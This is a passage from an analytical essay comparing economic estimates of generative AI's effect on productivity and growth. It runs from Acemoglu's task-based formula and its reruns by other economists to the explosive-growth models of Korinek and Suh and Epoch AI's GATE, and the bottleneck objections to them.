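He thought this modest response reasonable because firms that use generative AI do not seem to need huge investments of their own. Spending by AI developers, which is separate, has since become enormous. In a second version, he assumed that firms would invest as much as they did in response to earlier automation, which raised the upper estimate to between 1.4 and 1.56 per cent.

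Acemoglu regards TFP as a better measure of the benefit than the larger GDP figure. The extra investment raises GDP but does not add to welfare, because a country that builds more offices and computers has fewer resources left for consumption in the meantime.

### The reduction for hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu then argued that even 0.66 per cent could be too high, because the experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. He calls a task easy to learn when it has a clear measure of success, as when a program has to pass a fixed set of tests. In a hard-to-learn task, such as deciding how to handle a dispute between two employees, the right decision depends on the circumstances and there is no objective result to learn from, so AI mostly has to imitate people.

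He classified at most 73 per cent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumed that AI would save a quarter as much in the others. The average saving then falls to about 80 per cent of its original size:

0.73 + (0.27 × 0.25) = 0.80

This lowers the TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.53 per cent and puts the upper limit for GDP at 0.90 per cent.

The argument for a cut is sound, since researchers prefer tasks they can grade, but the size of the cut is a guess, and Acemoglu calls the assumptions speculative. None of the experiments he uses compares the savings on easy and hard tasks, and nothing in his calculation supports one-quarter over one-half. Using one-half would make the TFP gain 0.57 per cent, so the choice matters less than any of the three main inputs.

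### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu identifies four ways AI can raise productivity. His calculation includes the first two, in which AI takes over tasks or helps people do them.

The third is better automation of tasks that machines already do, such as an automatic security check that catches more attacks. He left it out because generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation, citing a negative correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to robots or routine manual work. That is a good reason to ignore factory robots, but not office software. The formula omits, for example, any gains from using AI to improve the automated systems that already handle many customer contacts.

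The fourth is the creation of new tasks, which also covers new ways of organising production. Acemoglu accepts that these could raise productivity much more. He excluded them partly because he doesn't think AI research is currently directed at creating them, and partly because some would be harmful, such as producing deepfakes or designing addictive apps.

Acemoglu used a study of Instagram and TikTok by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues to show how harmful tasks could distort GDP. People would pay to use these apps as long as others do, but would prefer that nobody used them. He took from the study that each user brings in about $53 a month in revenue while society loses the equivalent of $19. If new AI tasks of this kind raised GDP by 2 per cent, the same ratio would make people 0.72 per cent worse off (2 × 19/53). He calls the exercise very speculative. It is a useful warning about GDP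 as a measure, but it isn't evidence that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones.

He also left out faster science because he thought large advances of this sort were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. The models that predict growth of 18 to 30 per cent a year rest on the opposite assumption about AI's role in research.

Every exclusion except that of harmful tasks lowers the estimate. "No more than" 0.66 per cent is therefore a limit only on savings on existing tasks, though people often read it as a limit on everything AI could do for productivity.

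### Whether the inputs freeze the technology of 2023

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why his conclusion differs so much from those of other academic economists. Much of the difference arises because his formula estimates AI's effects over a decade using inputs from its first year or so of wide use. Noy and Zhang tested GPT-3.5, and the profitability figure uses costs from 2022 and 2023. The instructions for the exposure ratings describe a model that can take in about 2,000 words at a time and has no access to facts from the past year unless the user supplies them, limits that AI models passed long ago.

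Acemoglu's paper contains a partial reply. He points out that the exposure estimates already account for future improvements, because they include computer vision and software that developers had yet to build around language models. He also calculated the effects of larger savings and cheaper chips, and the gain stayed around 0.9 per cent. He expects the next tasks to be harder than the first ones, so better AI may not increase the savings per task.

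The reply is strongest on exposure, because the raters did look ahead and his 20 per cent is not far below Goldman Sachs' figure. It is weakest on profitability. So little vision work was worth automating mainly because each firm had to build its own system, and cheaper chips do not change that. The evidence on the size of the saving is mixed. Later experiments with programmers found smaller savings than the first one did, but newer AI can do more of each task.

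Acemoglu's inputs describe what the AI of 2023 would add to productivity if firms used it wherever it was already profitable, judging by the costs of custom-built vision systems. His figure of 0.66 per cent is a reasonable estimate of that narrow effect. It is an upper limit for the decade only if cheaper and better AI will add little, an assumption he supports more with argument than with data.

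The estimate was slightly higher, at 0.71 per cent, in an earlier draft. In the version published in the journal *Economic Policy*, Acemoglu acknowledges that any forecast of AI's effect on the economy must rest on speculative assumptions, but maintains that existing estimates of exposure and savings make very large gains hard to reach.

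## What happens when Acemoglu's formula gets other inputs

Since 2024, several groups of economists have rerun Acemoglu's formula with different estimates of how much work AI could do, how much of that work firms would hand over to it and how much they would save. Because they kept the method nearly the same, their results show how much the inputs alone can change the estimate. The main estimates of AI's contribution to US total factor productivity (TFP) growth range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points (pp) a year to about 1.1 pp.

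### A different reading of the same studies

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, drew largely on the same studies as Acemoglu but got a result ten times as high. They calculated a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068). They kept Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs, 0.57, and changed the other three inputs.

Exposure makes the largest difference, because Aghion and Bunel raised it from 20 to 60 per cent of the economy. The 60 per cent comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study that rated the abilities jobs require, not the tasks people do. It is also not a share of GDP, but they assume the GDP share would be similar as long as exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries. Exposed tasks are concentrated, however, with Goldman Sachs putting exposure at 46 per cent in office work and 6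 per cent in construction. The two task-based studies Aghion and Bunel cite give 18.5 and 19.9 per cent, so their main estimate uses by far the highest available figure.

They have a better case on profitability. They point out that Acemoglu's 23 per cent implies that AI will get no cheaper to use for a decade. They assumed instead that costs would fall by 22 per cent a year, the recent trend for computing, and used projections by Svanberg and colleagues to estimate that about half of exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80 per cent. The estimate of half may be too high for custom-built vision systems, but it may well be too low for language AI that firms can rent.

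The 40 per cent saving is an average of three experiments, including the one with programmers that Acemoglu left out. For customer service, Aghion and Bunel used 25 per cent instead of 14 because, in their reading, the agents gained 14 per cent in the first month and about 25 per cent once they were used to the assistant. The higher figure seems right for a ten-year forecast, though it still comes from one company.

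The formula gives 0.07 pp a year, the same as Acemoglu's result, when every input is set to the lowest value they considered plausible, and 1.24 pp when every input is set to the highest. They call 0.68 pp their median estimate, but it comes from one chosen set of inputs and is not the median of a distribution.

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate from history. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War and by 3.1 per cent from 1921 to 1932, when factories were switching to electricity. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent a year as computers and the internet spread after 1995. If AI had a similar effect, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth based on electricity, or 0.8 based on computers and the internet. In both cases growth later fell back, so these are effects on the level of productivity rather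 than its long-run growth rate.

Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Factories at first kept the layout of water-powered mills, where one central shaft drove every machine. Owners could rearrange the floor into an assembly line only after each machine had its own motor. Aghion and Bunel expect a similar delay while firms reorganise around AI, but they count the delay from the early days of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains are due soon.

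The comparison attributes the whole acceleration to one technology, although Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war. Still, the two methods agree fairly well once both are expressed as labour productivity, which is what the historical figures measure. A TFP gain of 0.68 pp corresponds to a labour productivity gain of about 1 pp.

### What counts as an exposed task

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, changed Acemoglu's inputs less and got a result closer to his. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Arnon kept the 23 per cent for profitability but doubled exposure to 40 per cent, using the same ratings as Acemoglu.

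The difference comes from how to read those ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do, and gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for use in comparisons. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages. He meant to leave out tasks where AI could do half the work or less, so he dropped the category with a score of 0.5, but that category contains tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 per cent of the work.

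| Part of the task AI could do | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 90% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90 to 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Arnon's reading is correct under the original definitions. Using 40 per cent in Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing else raises his ten-year TFP gain from 0.66 to 1.3 per cent. The same figure would lower Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to 0.46 percentage points a year.

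Arnon also added a timetable. With earlier technologies, 40 to 50 per cent of workers were using the new tool at work ten years after it reached the mass market. He expects AI to add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. Over the longer run, he assumes that the average labour saving rises from 25 to 40 per cent and the affected share of the economy grows from just under 10 to about 15 per cent. The total gain reaches nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

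So most of the gain in his projection comes after the ten years that other studies cover. Two of his choices probably make the 1.5 per cent too low. He starts from 23 per cent, the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs, and he assumes that GDP rises only as much as TFP, which leaves out the extra investment that usually follows.

### Links between industries

The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates a gain for each industry and then combines the industries in a general-equilibrium model. It finds that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth.

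A presentation of the work, also titled *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), gives the inputs. The economists assumed a 30 per cent gain on exposed tasks in their main scenarios. In the low scenario, 23 per cent of firms adopt AI. In the high one, 40 per cent do, and software built around the models lets AI help with more tasks. The 23 per cent here is a share of firms, not of tasks as in Acemoglu's paper.

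Even the low result is nearly four times Acemoglu's, although the adoption figure is the same and the gain per task is only slightly larger. Much of the difference comes from which costs AI is assumed to reduce. Acemoglu scaled his saving down by almost half because he assumed AI saves labour but not rent or equipment. The OECD economists applied the full 30 per cent to all costs, reasoning that someone who finishes a task sooner also frees a desk and a computer sooner. That is fair over ten years, since most firms could move to a smaller office in that time, but less so over two or three.

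The model also includes savings that firms pass on through supply chains. Suppose households spend $100 a year in shops, and the shops spend $20 of it on accounting firms and $80 on their own staff and premises. AI lets both kinds of firm produce the same output with 10 per cent less of every input. The accountants' bill falls to $18, so the shops' costs fall to $98, and the shops save 10 per cent of that. The same goods now cost $88.20, a saving of $11.80. Weighting the two 10 per cent savings by $20 and $80 would give only $10.

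The extra $1.80 arises only because the shops now need less accounting for each sale. If AI saved them 10 per cent of their own staff and premises but nothing on the goods and services they buy, the total would be $10. Acemoglu's calculation covers only labour and capital, so it already includes the benefit of cheaper suppliers and does not need a multiplier.

A model of this kind can also magnify a doubtful input. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 pp a year for a decade. That alone would compound to 16 per cent, but Cunningham reports that GDP in their model ends up almost 30 per cent higher, partly because of effects through supply chains and investment. They took the 1.5 pp partly from Goldman Sachs, whose figure refers to labour productivity and already allows for extra investment. The model treats it as a gain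 in TFP and then adds investment again, so it appears to count some of the gain twice.

### The drag from slow-growing industries

The OECD model makes a second correction, this time downwards, for an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When some industries improve much faster than others, their products become cheaper, and the slower industries can take up a growing share of spending. Further progress in the fast industries then adds less to growth in the whole economy.

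In a hypothetical economy, 50 people work in offices and 50 in care homes. Each produces one unit of service a year, and customers want the two services in equal amounts. AI raises output per office worker by 20 per cent. Multiplying this by the offices' half share of the economy gives a gain of 10 per cent. But customers want more office work only if they also get more care, so about five workers move to the care homes and the output of both services rises by 9.1 per cent. A second 20 per cent improvement adds 8.2 per cent, because offices now employ only 45 of the 100 workers.

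If the five workers could not change jobs, the economy would gain nothing, because the offices could produce 60 units but customers would want only 50. Moving people into the slow-growing industry therefore raises total output, even though it looks like a shift towards less productive work.

The OECD's results follow the same logic. The drag is small if customers buy more of what gets cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely. It becomes serious only if neither is true. US computer manufacturing is an encouraging example. Its productivity rose by about 800 per cent between 1995 and 2007, but its share of the economy fell only from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent because customers bought so many more computers.

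Arnon, by contrast, expects shifts between industries to raise growth. In his projection, the industries most exposed to AI, which were already improving faster than average, take a larger share of the economy, and this permanently adds almost 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. For AI to cause this shift, people would have to spend more in total on services as they get cheaper. The OECD economists note that fast-improving industries have usually lost share, so it is doubtful that the effect is positive.

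### Estimates for Europe

The IMF working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to 31 countries. It combined published exposure ratings into 44 scenarios and used European data to estimate which industries and countries adopt AI. Wages mattered most, because AI saves more where workers cost more. The preferred scenario gives a TFP gain of 1.1 per cent, almost 60 per cent above Acemoglu's figure for the United States. Higher exposure accounts for nearly all of the difference.

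The difference is larger in yearly terms, because the IMF economists spread their gain over five years and Acemoglu spread his over ten. The formula gives only the total gain once firms have adopted AI to the extent set by the inputs, so the author has to choose how long that takes. Misch and colleagues chose five years because they expected AI's abilities and costs to change too much over ten for fixed inputs to make sense. That choice alone doubles their yearly figure, to about 0.2 pp.

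Richer countries gain more. The estimate for Luxembourg, which has high wages and a large financial sector, is 2 per cent, more than four times Romania's. AI could therefore make Europe's poorer countries catch up more slowly.

Misch and colleagues also considered three kinds of regulation: licensing and training requirements for particular occupations, data privacy laws and the EU's AI Act. They assumed that these rules would halve AI exposure wherever they apply, which is midway between no effect and a complete ban, and found that Europe's gain would then fall by more than 30 per cent. Since the gain is proportional to exposure, regulated work accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the total gain, and cutting exposure by a quarter instead of a half would reduce the gain by about 15 per cent. The occupational rules and the AI Act have the largest effects. Misch and colleagues did not weigh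 these losses against the benefits of the rules, such as safety and privacy. In a later article, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), they argued that larger gains also depend on deepening the EU's single market.

Antonin Bergeaud got a somewhat higher figure in a paper for a European Central Bank (ECB) conference, and his figure is often quoted as the ECB's own estimate. According to Cunningham, Bergeaud used GPT-4 to rate almost 17,000 tasks and found a gain of 3.5 per cent for the euro area over ten years. Allowing for how well prepared each country is lowered the gain to 2.9 per cent, or about 0.3 percentage points a year.

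*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) finds that each country's gain depends on its mix of industries as well as on how fast its firms adopt AI. The five industries most exposed to AI, which include finance and professional services, make up about a quarter of the US economy but only about 15 per cent of Italy's or Japan's. The paper estimates that AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and Britain, and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan.

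The table lists the main estimates in order of size.

| Estimate | Main changes from Acemoglu | Region | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | none | United States | 0.07 pp |
| Arnon | 40% exposure, gradual adoption | United States | 0.15 pp |
| Misch and colleagues | higher exposure, five years instead of ten | Europe | 0.2 pp |
| Bergeaud | new task ratings, national preparedness | Euro area | 0.3 pp |
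| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | savings on all costs, industry links, up to 40% adoption | United States | 0.25 to 0.6 pp |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% exposure, 50% profitable, 40% saving | United States | 0.68 pp |

Across the American studies, estimates of how much AI saves on a task vary the least, from 25 to 40 per cent, while estimates of exposure vary by a factor of three. Most of the exposure ratings are based on the language models of 2023, so they probably understate what AI can do in late 2026.

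### Conversations instead of ratings

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, replaced expert ratings with records of what people use AI for. In November 2025 it sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without help and how long it took the user with Claude's help. It matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET and weighted them by wages and by each task's share of working time. It assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample.

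By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut that time by 80 per cent. If the whole US economy adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP growth by about 1.1. Anthropic describes this as an exercise, not a prediction, because it leaves out future improvements in models and obstacles to adoption.

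Conversations are better evidence than ratings of which tasks people find AI useful for, and they cover far more kinds of work than a handful of experiments. But they are poor evidence of how much time people save, because the records end when the user leaves the chat and miss the time spent checking and correcting the answer. If someone finishes a 90-minute task in 18 minutes and then spends half an hour checking it, the saving falls from 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

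Anthropic's formula magnifies that error. The *Supplemental Appendix* to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) explains why the size of a gain depends on how you express it. A worker who needs 40 per cent less time can do 67 per cent more tasks an hour, but earlier papers recorded this as a 40 per cent gain. Anthropic used the logarithm of the speed-up, which lies between the two measures. For a 40 per cent time saving it gives 51 per cent, so the choice matters little. For an 80 per cent saving it gives 161 per cent, about twice the time saving. In the example with half an hour of checking, the measured gain falls from 161 to 63 per cent, a reduction of about three-fifths.

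The logarithm is correct if people buy more work as it gets cheaper, so that their total spending on it stays the same. If they buy no more, the economy gains only the time saved on the original amount of work.

Claude's estimates of its own usefulness are another weak point. Anthropic tested how well Claude estimates task times on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the hours. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, but they tended to be too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The test also covered only programming. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and a speed-up on those may not carry over to the rest of an occupation's work.

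Anthropic cut the productivity estimate by about half in January 2026 when it took failures into account. The Decoder reports that when other software sent the requests, Claude succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent of those that would take more than five hours. Success fell much more slowly with task length in ordinary chats, where users can correct Claude along the way. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the revised range as 0.7 to 1.2 pp a year, which also allows for steps that AI doesn't speed up and that hold back the rest of the job. The original figure leaves out tasks with fewer than 200 conversations, and Adhikari calculates that including them would raise it to around 5 pp.

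Anthropic's and Acemoglu's TFP estimates differ by a factor of about sixteen. Adhikari attributes the whole gap to the time saved per task, since both find that AI reaches 18 to 20 per cent of wages, but their assumptions about adoption alone account for a factor of more than four. Acemoglu assumed that firms would use AI for only 23 per cent of exposed tasks, while Anthropic assumed universal adoption. Anthropic can reasonably treat a conversation as a sign that AI was worth using for that person, but this doesn't show that every firm with similar work would find it worthwhile.

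### The 2026 estimates

The OECD economists have raised the top of their range since 2024. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) put the US gain at 0.3 to 0.7 pp of TFP a year, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, put it at up to 0.9 pp. They still assume that AI saves 30 per cent on each task, close to the average of the experiments they reviewed outside programming. The increase seems to come mainly from faster adoption. The G7 study added a scenario in which AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did, and about 60 per cent of American firms use it in their core business by 2034. In official surveys at the time of the 2024 paper, adoption was 5 to 15 per cent in most countries.

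A group that includes Carol Corrado and Jonathan Haskel reached a similar figure with a different method. According to the programme of the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session, they modelled AI as a tool for producing innovations, such as new software, which other firms then use. They based their projections on recent investment in software, research and data instead of task ratings. Their central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 pp a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 pp in Europe. The US figure is within the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 pp. Because the two methods share so few inputs, this agreement is some evidence for the result. The estimate also depends on the recent boom in software investment continuing to pay off as it has so far.

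## Models that predict growth of 18 to 30 per cent a year

The task-based estimates take the number of workers as given and calculate how much more those workers could produce with AI. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, which predicts growth of 18 per cent a year, and Epoch AI's GATE model, which predicts 30 per cent, AI eventually does all the work, so firms can add AI workers as fast as they can build computers. AI could also speed up growth by taking over research, because the supply of new ideas would no longer depend on the number of human researchers. Neither headline figure includes that effect on the wider economy.

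### Workers that firms can build

In the standard growth model, investment alone cannot keep growth high. If capital earns a third of income, a country that doubles its machines, buildings and vehicles but not its workforce produces only about 26 per cent more (2^(1/3) = 1.26). The next doubling takes twice as much investment and again adds about 26 per cent, so growth from investment fades.

If machines can do everything that people do, a country can double both its workforce and its equipment by building more machines, and output doubles too. Part of the extra output pays for more machines, so a shortage of people no longer slows growth. The growth rate then depends on how much a dollar's worth of machines produces and how much of that output the country reinvests.

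### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into steps much smaller than the tasks in O*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' expressions. They rank these steps by complexity, ideally measured by how much computation a machine needs for each.

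An automation frontier moves up this ranking by a steady percentage each year, much as computing power has grown. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the frontier. If human work can become complex without limit, some tasks always remain for people, but if the human brain sets a limit, the frontier eventually passes it and machines can do every task.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
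|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, never all of them | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 per cent a year in the business-as-usual scenario, while growth reaches 18 per cent in the two AGI scenarios. The dates for AGI are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

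The 18 per cent does not depend on those dates. It comes from a formula for an economy in which machines can do everything:

growth = (A − δ − ρ) / η = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

A is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, here 50 cents. δ is the 10 cents of that output used to replace machines that wear out. ρ is the 4 per cent return that households want for waiting a year to consume. η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rapidly rising consumption. A value of 2 means that growth is half of what remains after subtracting δ and ρ from A. The five-year scenario reaches the same growth rate sooner.

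The result is very sensitive to A. Halving A from 0.5 to 0.25 and changing nothing else reduces growth from 18 to 5.5 per cent a year. Korinek and Suh call their inputs standard, but their economy starts with output of about 46 cents per dollar of capital, roughly twice the 23 cents in Epoch AI's figures for the world. Machines that do skilled work might well produce more per dollar than today's warehouses and lorries, so an A of 0.5, or 50 cents per dollar, is not necessarily too high. But nobody has measured the figure for such an economy, and Korinek and Suh present their simulations as illustrations.

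Wages collapse because a worker whom a machine can replace earns no more than it would cost to use the machine. With the paper's starting values, wages in the 20-year scenario end up about 64 per cent below their initial level. Cunningham gives a fall of about 85 per cent for this scenario, but that figure comes from a separate example with a fixed amount of capital.

Korinek and Suh also tested a version with a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If this resource accounts for 10 per cent of production, doubling everything else raises output by 87 per cent instead of 100. The shortfall builds up with every doubling, and growth eventually stops.

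### Ideas without human researchers

To get 18 per cent, Korinek and Suh also assume that technology stops improving once machines can do everything. In an extension, they let it improve through research. Any number of firms can use the same idea at once, unlike a machine, so a workforce that doubles and also finds more ideas can more than double its output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives this as one of three main reasons to expect very fast growth. The other two are the speed at which the AI workforce could expand and the jump in output if automation happened within a short period.

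In words, the number of new ideas each year depends on the existing stock of ideas and the amount of research:

new ideas per year = (existing ideas)^θ × research effort

In symbols, with A now standing for the level of technology and Ȧ for its yearly increase:

Ȧ = A^θ × K^Γ × L^(1−Γ)

K is the computers and equipment used in research, L is the number of human researchers, and Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do. If θ is below 1, a constant research effort produces ever slower percentage growth, because new ideas do not increase in proportion to existing knowledge. Research can expand only slowly when Γ is low, because it depends on the number of people, which grows slowly. As Γ approaches 1, research can expand as fast as the economy can supply machines. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on research because he did not expect large scientific gains to reach the economy within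 ten years.

Growth accelerates when

Γ / [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1

where Φ is the share of ordinary production that machines can do. A 1 per cent improvement in technology makes the economy richer, and after reinvestment the stock of machines is 1/(1 − Φ) per cent larger. This raises research effort by Γ/(1 − Φ) per cent. Keeping growth steady takes an increase of 1 − θ per cent. If the economy supplies more than that, each round of improvement is faster than the last.

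Suppose research effort has to rise by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in technology (θ = −2). If machines do a third of research and a third of production, the left-hand side is 0.17, far below the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth. It reaches 1 when machines do three-quarters of both. If they do all the research but only a third of production, it is 0.5, so growth would rise but not accelerate, because the economy could not supply machines to the laboratories fast enough.

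Above the threshold, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, shortly after year ten in Korinek and Suh's simulation. Real output cannot become infinite, so the result shows only that growth would keep rising until something outside the model stopped it. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to eventually hold back both production and research.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In the GATE model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

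The Epoch AI paper starts from Nvidia's H100, a chip for training AI that costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 calculations a second. GATE converts computing power into "digital workers" by dividing it by the amount a task needs. If a task needed 10^14 calculations a second, one chip would supply ten workers. At the model's starting rates, hardware performance per dollar rises 27.5 per cent a year and software efficiency rises 70 per cent. Each year a dollar therefore buys more than twice as many digital workers as the year before (1.275 × 1.70 = 2.17), although the gains slow as chips and software approach physical and technical limits.

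In the automation part of the model, AI's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it. Beyond a starting point, every tenfold increase in computing power automates the same additional share of tasks until none are left. Full automation is therefore an assumption, and only its timing is left open. Epoch AI also assumes that software can replace people in every job, including physical ones, though it concedes that in practice the software would need equipment such as robots.

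An imaginary planner decides how much the world invests, knowing how AI will develop and aiming to make people's lifetime consumption as valuable as possible. Because full automation is worth so much, the planner spends enormous sums long before AI produces much. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best amount to invest in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. Goldman Sachs put actual AI investment in 2026 at $1.1 trillion.

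GATE has optional settings for uncertainty about how far automation can go and for developers who capture only part of the value of their research. With both switched on, initial investment is still 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they are not sure why the real figure is so much lower, but take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the dates the model predicts, which depend on investment on this scale.

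On GATE's default settings, growth passes 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year when it has automated between half and 70 per cent. GATE leaves out all technical progress except in AI hardware and software, partly because including it could make output infinite, as it does in Korinek and Suh's extension. GATE's 30 per cent growth comes from the growing number of digital workers, and AI-driven discoveries in medicine or energy, for example, would add to that growth. AI Frontiers nevertheless groups Epoch AI's team with economists who expect AI to automate the production of ideas.

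Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, expects growth of 30 per cent a year to take more than a decade to arrive, and he thinks the model may be wrong. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2045 as a rough date for AI that could replace a remote worker. In GATE's default run, the economy would by then have been growing by about 30 per cent a year for roughly a decade.

### The bottleneck objection

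Economists say production has "weak links" when one poor component limits the value of all the others. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 by the failure of a rubber O-ring, although millions of dollars' worth of other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes how the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the idea to AI. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and the US economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

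How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero if production needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it were 1, unlimited AI in even a small share of tasks would make output unlimited. Both models set it below 1.

Suppose AI can supply unlimited amounts of a share s of all tasks, while people do the rest exactly as before. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

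(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the result for the values in the two models.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.17 (lowest in GATE) | σ = 0.5 (Korinek and Suh) | σ = 0.61 (GATE's default) | σ = 0.83 (highest in GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.07 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 6 times |
| 50% | 1.15 times | 2 times | 2.9 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 10 times | 35 times | 100,000 times |
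| 99% | 2.5 times | 100 times | 1,200 times | 10 billion times |

With half of all tasks automated, the gains in the table range from 15 per cent to 32-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of something that accounts for 2 per cent of the economy makes the economy only about 2 per cent richer. This helps to explain why overall growth barely changed while computing power grew so much.

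Epoch AI's default elasticity of substitution is roughly the middle of published estimates for the economy as a whole, which run from 0.45 to 0.87. The GATE paper acknowledges that there is very little evidence on how well AI's tasks can substitute for those that people still do. In proving their condition for accelerating growth, Korinek and Suh avoid the problem by setting the elasticity to 1, which removes the bottleneck.

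In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti use the history of US industries since the 1950s to estimate how weak links affect growth. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Automation has helped mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. AI continues this shift, but in their preliminary results the whole economy takes a long time to speed up. One of their projections has output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by then, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

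GATE also omits a bottleneck that Baumol described, the drag on growth as spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly. A reader commenting on *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a blog post about the model, points out that GATE has only one consumer product, so spending cannot shift in this way. Epoch AI lists this omission among the model's limitations.

### The modellers' reply

Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE produces very fast growth even though its tasks already depend on one another. They ran it with both investment settings on and with displaced workers unable to move to other tasks, which makes the bottlenecks as tight as possible. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. They argue that a sceptic who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal is choosing the answer in advance.

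This is a good reply to the argument that a few hard-to-automate tasks must keep growth near 3 per cent. But the growth rates at 30 or 40 per cent automation last only while the automated share keeps rising. If automation stopped at 30 per cent and displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise output to only about 2.5 times its starting level at GATE's default elasticity. At 20 per cent growth a year, output would reach that level in five years. Partial automation therefore gives output a one-off rise, even if a large one, and GATE predicts a decade or more of fast growth because it assumes that more tasks will soon be automated.

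Once machines can do every task, no human bottleneck remains and the elasticity no longer matters. The disagreement is about the last few per cent of tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who expects AI to add 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year for about 20 years. He thinks AI will remain worse than the best people at tasks such as giving massages, tasting food and running for president. Korinek and Suh allow for a similar limit, since societies may choose to keep human judges and priests even when machines could do the work.

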